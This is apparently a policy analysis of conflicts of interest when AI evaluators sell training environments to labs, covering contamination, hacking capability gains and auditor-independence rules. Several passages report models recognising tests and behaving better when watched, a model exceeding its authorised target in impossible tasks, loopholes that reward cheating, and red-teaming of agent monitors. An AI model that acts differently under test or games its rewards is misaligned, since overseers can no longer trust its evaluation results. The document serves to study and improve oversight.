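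A tester's training material could make this problem worse by teaching a model what the tester's scenarios look like. In one of IBM's vulnerability games and in peralice's small experiment, models behaved better when the prompt suggested or announced a test. Recognising the tester's style might have the same effect, even if the prompt doesn't mention a test. The model's score would then improve even if it had memorised nothing and behaved no better outside tests.

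Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't help, because the model recognises the kind of scenario, not the particular task. Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, although a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. They can also vary how realistic a scenario looks and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

A lab can at least disclose how each test relates to its training. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and to explain how one of them related to the training and to the Hugging Face break-in. That test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra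 never did. The revised card adds that an absence of failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. If a lab buys a test from a company that also sells it training material, readers of the results would need to know how the two are related.

### What each safeguard can detect

The usual safeguards differ mainly in whether they can reveal a benefit from the seller's house style.

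| Safeguard | Reveals memorised copies? | Reveals a benefit from house style? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test by the seller | Yes, while the tasks stay private | No | The tasks may leak when the test runs |
| Fresh tasks by the seller | Yes | No | Their difficulty may differ from the old tasks' |
| Test by separate authors | Yes, if their tasks are private or new | Yes | It may measure a different skill |
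| Blind test run by a neutral body | Yes | Only if the task authors don't also sell similar training material | So far, it covers few subjects |

A held-out test can be exposed to the developer the first time an evaluator uses it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question, as happened with Arena's requests, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep the questions or train on them. Evaluators can avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but labs rarely share the weights of their best models.

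Fresh tasks avoid the problem for a while. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models had seen old flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze.

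noze treats the fall from 100% to 39% as a sign of how much of the perfect score belonged to the test and not the model. That is too strong a reading, because the new flaws may have been harder to exploit and there were only 20 of them. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could test an older model whose training ended before the disclosure of any of the flaws, old or new. Contamination couldn't affect that model's scores, so any drop would reflect difficulty. What the new test does confirm is that Astra is much better than Sol at this work: its lead was 21.5 points on the old flaws and 27.5 on the new ones.

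A test made of unsolved problems is hard to contaminate because there are no published solutions to train on. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model has to produce a proof that a computer can check, within a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none, so the test can't yet distinguish between those four. As people and AI systems publish solutions, Epoch can remove any problem solved before a model's training data ended and compare models on the rest. Few other fields have many important open problems with answers that a program can check.

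A test by separate authors is the most direct way to find the 25 missing points in the accounting example. Irregular ran its own hacking tests on Astra and Sol. The average success rate on its multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports large gains on challenges involving real software with no deliberately planted flaws. Because two organisations found a big improvement using different tasks, OpenAI's result is unlikely to have depended on the style of its own benchmark. The check would be weaker if OpenAI had also trained Astra on Irregular's material. Irregular's co-founder has said that the company helps train models, but has not said whose models.

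In blind testing, a third party controls the test instead of the seller or the lab. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a voluntary programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. According to NIST (2026), some participants supply original datasets and tasks that nobody else can access, and others submit models. NIST runs the tests, keeps the data private and publishes each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty. Developers can compare their models on the same data without being able to train on it.

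The programme is still small. It began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and results from a single model. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. None of the three tests covers hacking or resistance to manipulation, the subjects where it matters most for safety if the same company tests models and sells training material.

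Secluded data can also be written in a style that models have already trained on. A company that sells training tasks to labs could supply NIST with a dataset that nobody has seen, written by the same experts in the same way. NIST would be right to certify that no model had trained on it, but models from labs that bought the company's tasks could still have an advantage. Detecting that advantage would require the company to disclose which labs those were, and someone to test their models on a second dataset written by other people.

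## Whether the trade speeds up dangerous capabilities

A hacking environment that distorts a test can still make a model better at hacking, which is what its buyer wants. An evaluator's sales speed up a dangerous capability only if training on its material raises that capability, the lab had no equally good substitute coming soon, and the gain is significant compared with everything else improving the model. Published experiments give fairly good evidence that practice makes models better at hacking. Judging how easily a lab could replace a particular seller, and how much that seller adds to the lab's other progress, requires facts that labs keep private.

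### Training models on hacking tasks

For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues took 658 capture-the-flag challenges from a public teaching archive at Arizona State University. Two AI models solved 274 of them, and the researchers used 486 of the successful attempts for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The fine-tuned model performed better on 323 tasks from three other collections. The researchers had removed three training challenges that also appeared in those collections, so exact copies shouldn't explain the gain.

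In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues created training data for hacking without using working environments. They collected 6,188 solutions published after hacking competitions. One model played the hacker while another, which could see the published solution, made up the computer's responses. This produced 9,464 simulated attempts.

Two projects from 2026 used larger models. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned public records of software flaws into training tasks and fine-tuned a version of Qwen 3.5 on another model's successful attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, in which hacking tasks made up 4% of the mix and coding tasks 68%. Both projects report results on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software.

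| Training material | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486 attempts in working environments | Qwen3-32B | 323 capture-the-flag tasks | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| 9,464 simulated attempts | Qwen3-32B | The same 323 tasks | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Attempts on public software flaws | Qwen 3.5 397B | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% |
| Mixed tasks, 4% hacking | MiMo Pro, V2.5 to V2.6 | CyberGym | 40.0% | 94.0% |

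The gains from CTF-Dojo were mostly on easier tasks. Of the roughly 32 additional tasks the model solved, about 16 came from a high-school competition and only 5 from professional competitions. Cyber-Zero needed nearly 20 times as many examples to gain another 1.5 points. This suggests that an attempt in a working environment teaches more than a simulated one, though the gains may also have been levelling off. The starting model mattered too, since an older Qwen model of the same size gained only about 5 points from the Cyber-Zero material.

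Yang and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same type of task, so its 28.5-point gain may not carry over to other kinds of hacking. But the model outperformed its teacher, GLM 5.2, which scored 43.3% on the same test. A lab can therefore get useful training material from a model weaker than the one it hopes to produce.

Xiaomi's figures are harder to interpret. Each update to the model used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and hacking made up 4% of these, or about 63 tasks and 1,000 attempts. On ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack, the old model scored 0.2% and the new one 17.8%. But the score on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, also rose, from 19.0% to 71.9%. A model that improved this much at programming would probably have improved at hacking without any hacking tasks. Xiaomi also changed other parts of the training between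 the two models, so the contribution of the hacking tasks is unknown.

A model can also capture a flag by taking a shortcut. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that CTF-Dojo accepts an attempt for training once it produces the flag, without anyone examining how the model got it. Some of what a model learns this way may be a trick that works only in practice challenges, which makes the material worse for an evaluator but is mildly reassuring to someone worried about acceleration.

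### The rise in hacking scores

OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The scoring method makes this rise look larger than it would in single attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's measure gives a model 12 attempts at a task and needs only one of them to succeed. If every task were equally hard, scores of 27% and 76% would mean that about 2.6% and 11.2% of single attempts succeed, respectively. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this conversion is rough.

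OpenAI linked its models' growing hacking ability particularly to their working longer without help, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, post-training probably produced most of the rise in hacking ability. But post-training also includes tasks OpenAI made itself, better algorithms and more computing power, so this doesn't show how much of the rise came from environments OpenAI bought.

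Scores continued to rise in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found further improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit flaws that someone has already found.

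The evidence about finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their software and offered them up to $100 million in free use, so they may have found more flaws partly because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

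Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face break-in showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability.

None of these results isolates the share of progress due to purchased environments. To measure it, a lab could train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, leave the purchased hacking tasks out of one copy's training, and compare the two on tests written by unrelated authors. Anthropic made a similar comparison with its own environments for teaching a model when to stop. Nobody appears to have published one for hacking tasks bought from an evaluator.

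### What the lab would have trained on anyway

A seller adds only what the lab would have lacked without it. Let s be the seller's share of the lab's training material in some field, and r the part of that share that the lab would otherwise have replaced in time for the same model. The seller's additional contribution is

s(1 − r)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator supplies 5% of a lab's training material on hacking. Suppose also that if it stopped selling, the lab would replace 80% of that by buying elsewhere or building its own. The evaluator's sales then add 5% × 20%, or 1% of the material. If a year's progress in hacking were proportional to the material used, the sales would bring progress forward by less than four days.

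For ordinary tasks, 80% could well be too low. CTF-Dojo's software took half a second on average to turn a public challenge into a working environment, which could take an expert up to an hour. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. They believe Anthropic was working with more than a dozen, often as their first customer, probably because it wants environments to become cheap and interchangeable. OpenAI was building its own team to produce data.

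The additional contribution is larger when the expertise is scarce. Suppose the evaluator's tasks are realistic company networks designed by specialists whom no other seller employs, and the lab could replace only 20% of the tasks in time. The additional contribution rises to 5% × 80%, or 4%, which is about 15 days of a year's progress. If the model also learns most from these tasks, so that they make up 5% of the material but produce 25% of the gain, the contribution is 25% × 80%, or 20%, which is 73 days. All these numbers are invented, but the range from four days to more than two months shows how much depends on whether anyone else could have made the tasks.

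The formula can overstate the effect. If the lab could have made equally good tasks in six weeks, buying them can't bring the capability forward by much more than six weeks. But the formula also leaves out the other work the lab's engineers would have had to stop to make those tasks. Even an easily replaced seller therefore frees some of the lab's staff for other work, which might be dangerous capability research.

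The estimate also applies to only one company, not the whole trade. Suppose ten sellers together supply half of a lab's hacking material, and the other nine could replace any one of them. Each can truthfully say its own sales make almost no difference, but if all ten stopped, the lab might lose a lot of progress. One evaluator's decision not to sell may therefore achieve little, but it could matter if every experienced evaluator did the same.

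Purchased environments may also help trailing labs more than leading ones. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments did much to improve their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They give no measurement to support this, but it is plausible because a smaller developer has fewer people to build its own environments. Even if a sale hardly affects the world's most capable model, it could help a developer with weaker safeguards reach a similar capability sooner.

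### Other sources of progress

Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, also credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

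Gains from purchased environments can overlap with gains credited to algorithms. Estimates of algorithmic progress often count anything that produces more capability from the same computing power, and better training tasks can do that. A lab's claim that algorithms dominate therefore doesn't settle how much the tasks matter unless the lab separates the two contributions.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, so it doesn't reflect what the model later learns from reinforcement learning. A lab could stay within such a limit while buying environments that make its model better at hacking. Kaplan warns that the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which would presumably increase demand for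 environments.

AI systems are themselves speeding up research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation by METR, where Cotra works, into how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained pace reached before AI contributed much to the research.

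METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half, because Anthropic also had a reason to buy more computing power for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. On either estimate, an extra 1% from one seller in one field would be hard to notice, but an extra 20% in hacking would be noticeable.

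Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments. If hacking received 4% of that, the same as its share of Xiaomi's training mix, it would get $40 million. This is a rough indication of scale, since labs may well divide their money differently.

Spending on environments probably understates how important they are as a whole, and it is weak evidence of how much any one seller matters. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites at about $20,000 each. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI, which could reuse them for later models. The two also point out that pre-training could draw on the whole internet, whereas developers have to construct most tasks for reinforcement learning from scratch. Without suitable tasks, a lab can't use extra computing power for this kind of training.

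### Whether tests help labs more than the public

Some safety researchers worry that evaluators can speed up dangerous capabilities even without selling training material. In their view, a hard public test of software engineering or AI research shows a lab where its model is weak and gives its staff a score to raise, though the evaluator may have meant the test to warn the public.

Defenders of such tests reply that labs already have internal tests and many user complaints, so they learn little from another benchmark. Governments and the public have much less information. A law can't require stronger safeguards at a certain level of hacking ability unless someone can measure that level, and many politicians won't support restrictions until they see evidence that AI is becoming powerful. Defenders also argue that most tests are too small to train on, and that evaluators can keep the tasks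 private.

The strength of this worry depends on what a test measures. Ordinary customers don't want help with biological weapons, so a lab has little commercial reason to raise a model's score on a test of that ability. Customers do pay for models that are better at software engineering and research. Hacking is a harder case because companies will pay a great deal for a model that finds flaws in their own software, and the same ability helps criminals.

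Selling training material weakens an evaluator's defence against the charge that it speeds up dangerous capabilities. The evaluator can no longer say that its test is too small to matter for training if it also sells thousands of similar tasks. Keeping the test private doesn't prevent acceleration either if the lab can buy training material from the same experts. The evaluator's remaining defence is that the public benefits from the information its tests provide, but it can provide that information without selling training material.

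### Whether safety products can pay for themselves

The dispute is sharper over environments sold as safety products. Critics expect most of them to make models more useful in general. An environment that teaches a model to look up facts, for example, might reduce false statements, so its seller could call it safety work. But it would also make the model a better research assistant, and a lab would probably want it for that reason alone.

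Supporters answer that teaching models to lie less and stay within their instructions improves safety even before anyone solves the harder problems. When a model often makes careless false statements, a supervisor can't easily tell a dangerous deception from an ordinary one. If the model rarely lied, monitoring systems could raise an alarm at every lie. Critics reply that such training may remove the small, visible failures that would have warned the public, and make labs look more careful than they are.

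*The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, argues that some products can both improve safety and make a profit, and gives Irregular and Gray Swan as examples. It cites growing demand for ways to monitor and control AI agents. Computer security makes up about 5–10% of the IT market, and AI safety might one day reach a similar share. Companies can also raise money faster than charities, which matters if useful safety research comes to need tens of millions of dollars in computing power. The post accompanied Apollo's announcement that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, so its author had a stake in the argument.

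The post warns of "getting pulled sideways". Its first example is an organisation that sells safety evaluations to labs, finds that the labs also want capability evaluations and RL environments, and moves into that more profitable work. Patronus AI's history is fairly close to this, although it began by serving businesses and never presented itself mainly as a safety organisation.

*The case for AGI safety products* also addresses a justification companies might offer, that selling capability environments helps them grow and so increases their budget for safety. The post accepts that this could be true, but warns that founders will find it hard to judge honestly, because they could make a similar argument for nearly every profitable compromise.

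The acceleration estimate makes it easier to judge whether a company's safety work makes up for the effect of its sales. A modest amount of good safety research might make up for bringing a dangerous capability forward by four days, but the research would have to be exceptional to make up for two months. A company that wants credit for the safety work its sales pay for should therefore be able to say what share of its income goes to that work, and why its customers couldn't have bought the same environments elsewhere. The share would be easy to check if the company published its accounts, but whether a customer could have bought elsewhere would often depend on that customer's private plans.

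### Attack, defence and refusal

Training material for hacking can reward different behavior in the same simulated network. If the grader looks for a stolen flag, the model learns to attack. If it checks whether the model detected an intruder or repaired a flaw while keeping the service running, the model learns to defend. If it rewards refusing a harmful request, ignoring a hidden instruction or stopping at a boundary, the model learns restraint.

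CTF-Dojo mainly teaches models to attack, since they practise finding and exploiting weaknesses. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that others could misuse the techniques, and that their approach makes it easier to train a capable hacking agent. They hope defenders will use such agents to find flaws before attackers do.

Some researchers build environments for defence from the start. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a November 2025 workshop on training agents to defend networks, including those of governments and critical infrastructure. The participants came from universities, industry and government. But benchmarks still measure attack more than defence. Epoch AI describes only one of the roughly fifteen hacking benchmarks in its combined index as explicitly focused on defence.

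Attack and defence are hardest to tell apart when a model looks for flaws. Yang and colleagues named their trained model OpenAegis, after a shield in Greek mythology, to reflect its defensive purpose. They trained it both to trigger flaws and to repair them, but their main result is how often it triggers them. A defender needs that skill to confirm that a flaw is real, and an attacker needs it as a step towards exploiting one. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models partly because it was so good at building working attacks.

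Material that teaches refusal probably adds the least to hacking ability. A record of a successful prompt injection, paired with a better response, teaches a model whose instructions to follow but little about breaking into computers. This material can still have wider effects, because companies will give more work and more access to an agent that is hard to hijack. The attacks can also be dangerous if they leak, and an automated attacker can be used as is against any model it can reach.

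A refusal exercise can also contain a complete hacking task. A vendor may sell a lab a practice network with a grader that rewards only restraint, but the lab can write a different grader and train a model to attack the network.

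## Rules and contract terms that could separate testing from training sales

Outside evaluators have already agreed on some rules about money. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, published AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR staff contributed to it, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency.

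SecureBio explains in a statement of principles how it meets the AEF-1 standard. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding for the work, never accepts funding that depends on the results, and doesn't let developers control its research. It sometimes asks for-profit companies to cover the cost of a test. AEF-1 also covers personal investments. According to Kalkar and colleagues, people should stay out of an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company.

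These conditions mostly concern ownership and payment for testing. SecureBio also bars labs from training on any part of its evaluations, but it lists this rule among practices that go beyond AEF-1, which suggests that the standard has no such ban. An evaluator that also sold training environments to a lab would probably have to disclose the sales as a conflict of interest, but could apparently continue them.

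### What the 2026 proposals add

Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and standard terms of engagement so that labs can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Disclosure would reveal an auditor's contract to sell training material but wouldn't stop it, whereas the nonprofit could make the auditor choose between the contract and its accreditation.

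*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues say such evaluators should at least control what they publish, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid "significant commercial ties" or payments that depend on the outcome. The paper sets no threshold for such ties, but a large contract to sell training material would count as one on any ordinary reading.

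The restriction matters more for embedded evaluators than for those who test a model from outside. An embedded evaluator may see the lab's training environments and which tasks the lab's unreleased models still fail. If the evaluator's employer sold environments, it would learn what its competitors supply and what the lab is likely to buy next.

A commercial tie can also matter when the evaluator doesn't depend on it financially. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic formed a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation in September 2026. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude. Because Accenture is so large, Anthropic probably accounts for little of its income, so it could pass a test of financial independence and still have a reason to want Claude to look good.

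Kalkar and colleagues come closest to proposing a direct ban, arguing that an independent verifier shouldn't sell "remediation or advisory services" to a company it evaluates. Attack records sold for adversarial training are plainly remediation, because the lab buys them to fix weaknesses. It is less clear whether the term covers environments that teach a model accounting.

The paper also proposes that verifiers never earn more for finding more failures. A fixed testing fee doesn't achieve this if the tester also sells training material for the failures it finds.

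### The rule for financial auditors

American law is much more specific about auditors. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, forbids the auditor of a public company to sell that company eight kinds of service:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or human resources functions
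- brokerage, investment advice or investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

The act lets the board that oversees auditors add to this list. An auditor can still sell other services, including most tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The committee is made up of directors who supervise the audit for the shareholders.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, judges auditors' independence under its Rule 2-01. It considers whether a service gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, has the auditor audit its own work, or makes the auditor act as the client's management or advocate. The rule bans the first five services on the list unless it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor won't have to examine the results of the service during the audit.

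That exception shows why the rule singles out self-review. An auditor that built a client's accounting system would have to report its own mistakes, and might miss them because it would check the system using the same assumptions it made when building it. A smaller fee wouldn't help, so a limit on income can't replace a ban on auditing one's own work.

For AI evaluators, an equivalent rule could depend on whether the training material and the test cover the same ability. A company that sold prompt injections to a lab for training couldn't then test the lab's model for resistance to prompt injection. If it instead sold accounting environments and tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons, it would be reviewing little of its own work. The rule might allow that sale with approval, although the company would still have a financial reason to please the lab.

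It isn't clear who would give that approval. A lab's executives are a poor choice because they buy the material. Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as bodies that could receive evaluators' serious concerns, and these bodies might also decide whether to approve an evaluator's other sales. But Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, has ties to Gray Swan, so he would have to stay out of any decision about that company or its competitors.

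### What the law requires of AI evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its appendix on external evaluation commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. Unlike the rules for financial auditors, that commitment does not list forbidden services.

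Illinois will require auditors of large frontier developers to be "competent" and "financially independent" of them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law doesn't specify an authority to decide who qualifies. A company that gets most of its income from one lab would have trouble claiming to be independent of it. But a strict reading could also exclude any auditor that depends on the lab's audit fees. Courts or regulators will probably have to settle what the phrase means before the first audits in 2028.

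California's new scheme requires organisations that want official recognition as verifiers to show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers. An Ohio bill that hasn't become law would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence. Kalkar and colleagues mention no limit on sales of training material in their summary of these measures.

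A closer equivalent is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits. The auditor must not have sold the company non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterward. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The article doesn't cover a lab's tests of a new model before release.

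A 12-month rule would be more restrictive in AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a release tracker showing that leading labs average about two months between models. At that pace, a company that sold a lab one relevant environment would be barred from testing about six releases.

### Six options for one conflicted company

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year: $8 million from selling training environments to one lab, $1 million from testing that lab's models before release, and $1 million from other customers. Suppose also, as in the earlier example about candour, that the company has a 10% chance of losing all the lab's business if it writes a harsh report. These figures are invented to compare how different rules would affect the company's incentives.

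| Rule | Income from the lab at stake | Expected cost of a harsh report |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9 million | $900,000 |
| Disclosure, separate staff, or a ban on training with test tasks | $9 million | $900,000 |
| Pooled fund pays for testing, but environment sales continue | $8 million | $800,000 |
| Company keeps testing but stops selling the lab environments | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Lab may provide at most 30% of income, and the company finds no new customers | $0.43 million | $43,000 |
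| Pooled fund pays for testing, and environment sales stop | None | None |

**Publishing the share of income from training sales.** American public companies publish what they pay their auditor, split into audit fees, audit-related fees, tax fees and all other fees. If AI evaluators published a similar breakdown of their income, readers of the company's report on the lab's model would see that 80% of the company's income came from selling environments to that lab. The company would find it harder to present itself as independent, and critics would know which reports to check first. Disclosure could therefore discourage the company from softening its findings, even though it would still have the $9 million at stake.

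The disclosure has to state what share of the company's income comes from the lab. Otherwise, a company could truthfully say that half its income came from training sales "across the industry" without revealing that one customer accounted for nearly all of those sales. The disclosure should also cover contracts under negotiation, because a company hoping to sign an $8 million deal next month may have earned nothing from training so far. Labs might object that competitors could use the disclosures to work out how much they spend on training environments. Publishing percentages instead of dollar amounts would partly solve this.

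The company could have one team write test tasks and another write training tasks, with neither able to open the other's files. This would make test tasks less likely to end up in a training order. The company could also protect individual testers by not tying their pay or promotion to training sales. Rule 2-01 similarly forbids audit partners from being paid for selling a client other services.

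The lab should also have no access to the separate data. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to staff at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This addresses the risk that running a held-out test exposes its questions to the lab. The Google staff expect the guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies.

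Separating the two teams is expensive for a small company, which might have only two or three people who can write hard tasks in a given field. The chief executive would still be responsible for both teams and would know that the lab funded 90% of the company. If both teams hired from the same pool of experts, their tasks could still have the same style.

**A written ban on training with test tasks.** SecureBio, for example, bars labs from training on its evaluations. It keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest, since a gap could mean that the other tasks have leaked. It doesn't give labs the solutions to its private evaluations, and it reports only summary statistics so that a lab can't work out which tasks its model failed. It also marks its tasks with canary strings, unique sequences of characters that anyone can search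 for in a dataset to see whether it includes the test.

Every evaluator could easily adopt the ban, but enforcing it is harder. A lab that rewrote the tasks would remove the canary strings, and an evaluator can't search a lab's training data without permission. The contract should therefore give someone the right to inspect that data, and should cover graders, solutions, attempt logs and close variants as well as the tasks.

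Even a perfectly enforced ban would do little about the company in the example. At $1,000 per task, a price within the usual range, its $8 million in sales would come to 8,000 training tasks. The lab could train on all of them without using the test.

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no single funder be the "linchpin" of an evaluator and that AI companies not hold seats on its board. Failure First's *AI Safety Lab Independence Criteria* would limit any one customer or funder to 30% of an evaluator's operating revenue.

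To keep all $9 million from the lab under a 30% cap, the company would need a total income of $30 million, so it would have to raise its income from other customers from $1 million to $21 million a year. If it found no new customers, it could accept only about $430,000 from the lab. The cap is hardest on young evaluators because they often start with one big customer and there are only a few frontier labs to sell to.

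A company that got 25% of its income from each of four labs would also comply with a cap, even though all its income came from labs. It could still test models that it had helped to train. The EU's rule for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers instead limits what an auditor can earn from a client for permitted non-audit services to 70% of that client's average audit fee over the previous three years. If a lab had paid a company $1 million for testing in each of those years, the same rule would limit the company's environment sales to that lab to $700,000 the next year.

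**A rule could require a lab to use different firms for testing and supply.** The company would then have to stop either testing the lab or selling it environments. It would probably give up testing, since environments bring in eight times as much, and the lab would have to find another tester. Unlike the previous options, this rule addresses both self-review and training income.

The main drawback is the loss of expertise. Few organisations can build realistic hacking tests, and some of the best might give up testing to sell training material, which is more profitable. The harm to safety would be smaller than it seems, because testers could still report every successful attack to the lab.

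A ban would also need to cover companies with the same owner, or an evaluator could move its training business into a sister company. A company that sells training material to one lab and tests another is a harder case. It wouldn't be judging its own work, but it might be too harsh on its customer's competitor. Requiring disclosure of these sales seems more practical than banning them while there are so few evaluators.

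Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that labs pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by convening the founding members and providing the first money. This could be set up quickly, but the Forum is the labs' own industry body. Unless someone else ran the fund, evaluators would depend on the labs as a group instead of on a single lab.

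Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make payment compulsory and give control to a separate administrator, with no labs or evaluators on its governing body. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and a committee would judge the quality of the plans before comparing prices. The lab could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the evaluator itself. The administrator would pay when the evaluator reached agreed stages, such as completing data collection, regardless of the findings. A protected reserve would fund repeat tests that neither the lab nor the original evaluator could veto.

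Paying evaluators from a central fund has some experimental support. It was one of several changes that together made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more truthfully. Most of the bodies needed to run such a fund for AI don't exist yet. A voluntary fund would be easier to start but could run out of money. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board, but the trust still relies on Meta for further payments.

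For the company in the example, pooled funding alone would achieve very little, because it would replace only the $1 million testing fee and leave the $8 million environment contract in place. A fund would therefore need to refuse to hire evaluators that sell training material to the lab under test, or at least treat such sales as a conflict of interest when it chooses between bids.

### Auditing environments instead of selling them

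Evaluators could use their knowledge of how environments fail to review labs' training without becoming suppliers. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, Alex Meinke of Apollo Research argues that outsiders should examine how a lab trained a model as well as test the finished product. They would look at RL environments, reward signals, fine-tuning data, intermediate versions of the model, and how the lab responded to warning signs. Apollo would be a natural candidate for this work, so the proposal also suits its business.

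Testing only the final model can miss problems that were visible earlier. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be in a test in 2% of cases at first, rising to more than 20% during reinforcement learning. A model might also stop writing down such thoughts but still act on them. Anthropic reviews its environments for incentives to seek power, but it hasn't measured how well the reviews work and acknowledges that some bad environments got through.

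Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators search a random sample of a lab's environments for ways to cheat. If 1% of the environments had a serious loophole, a sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about a 95% chance, though the evaluators would still have to notice it. Sampling should also make labs more willing to cooperate, because this kind of material is mainly sensitive in bulk and the evaluators could work on company computers in the lab's offices.

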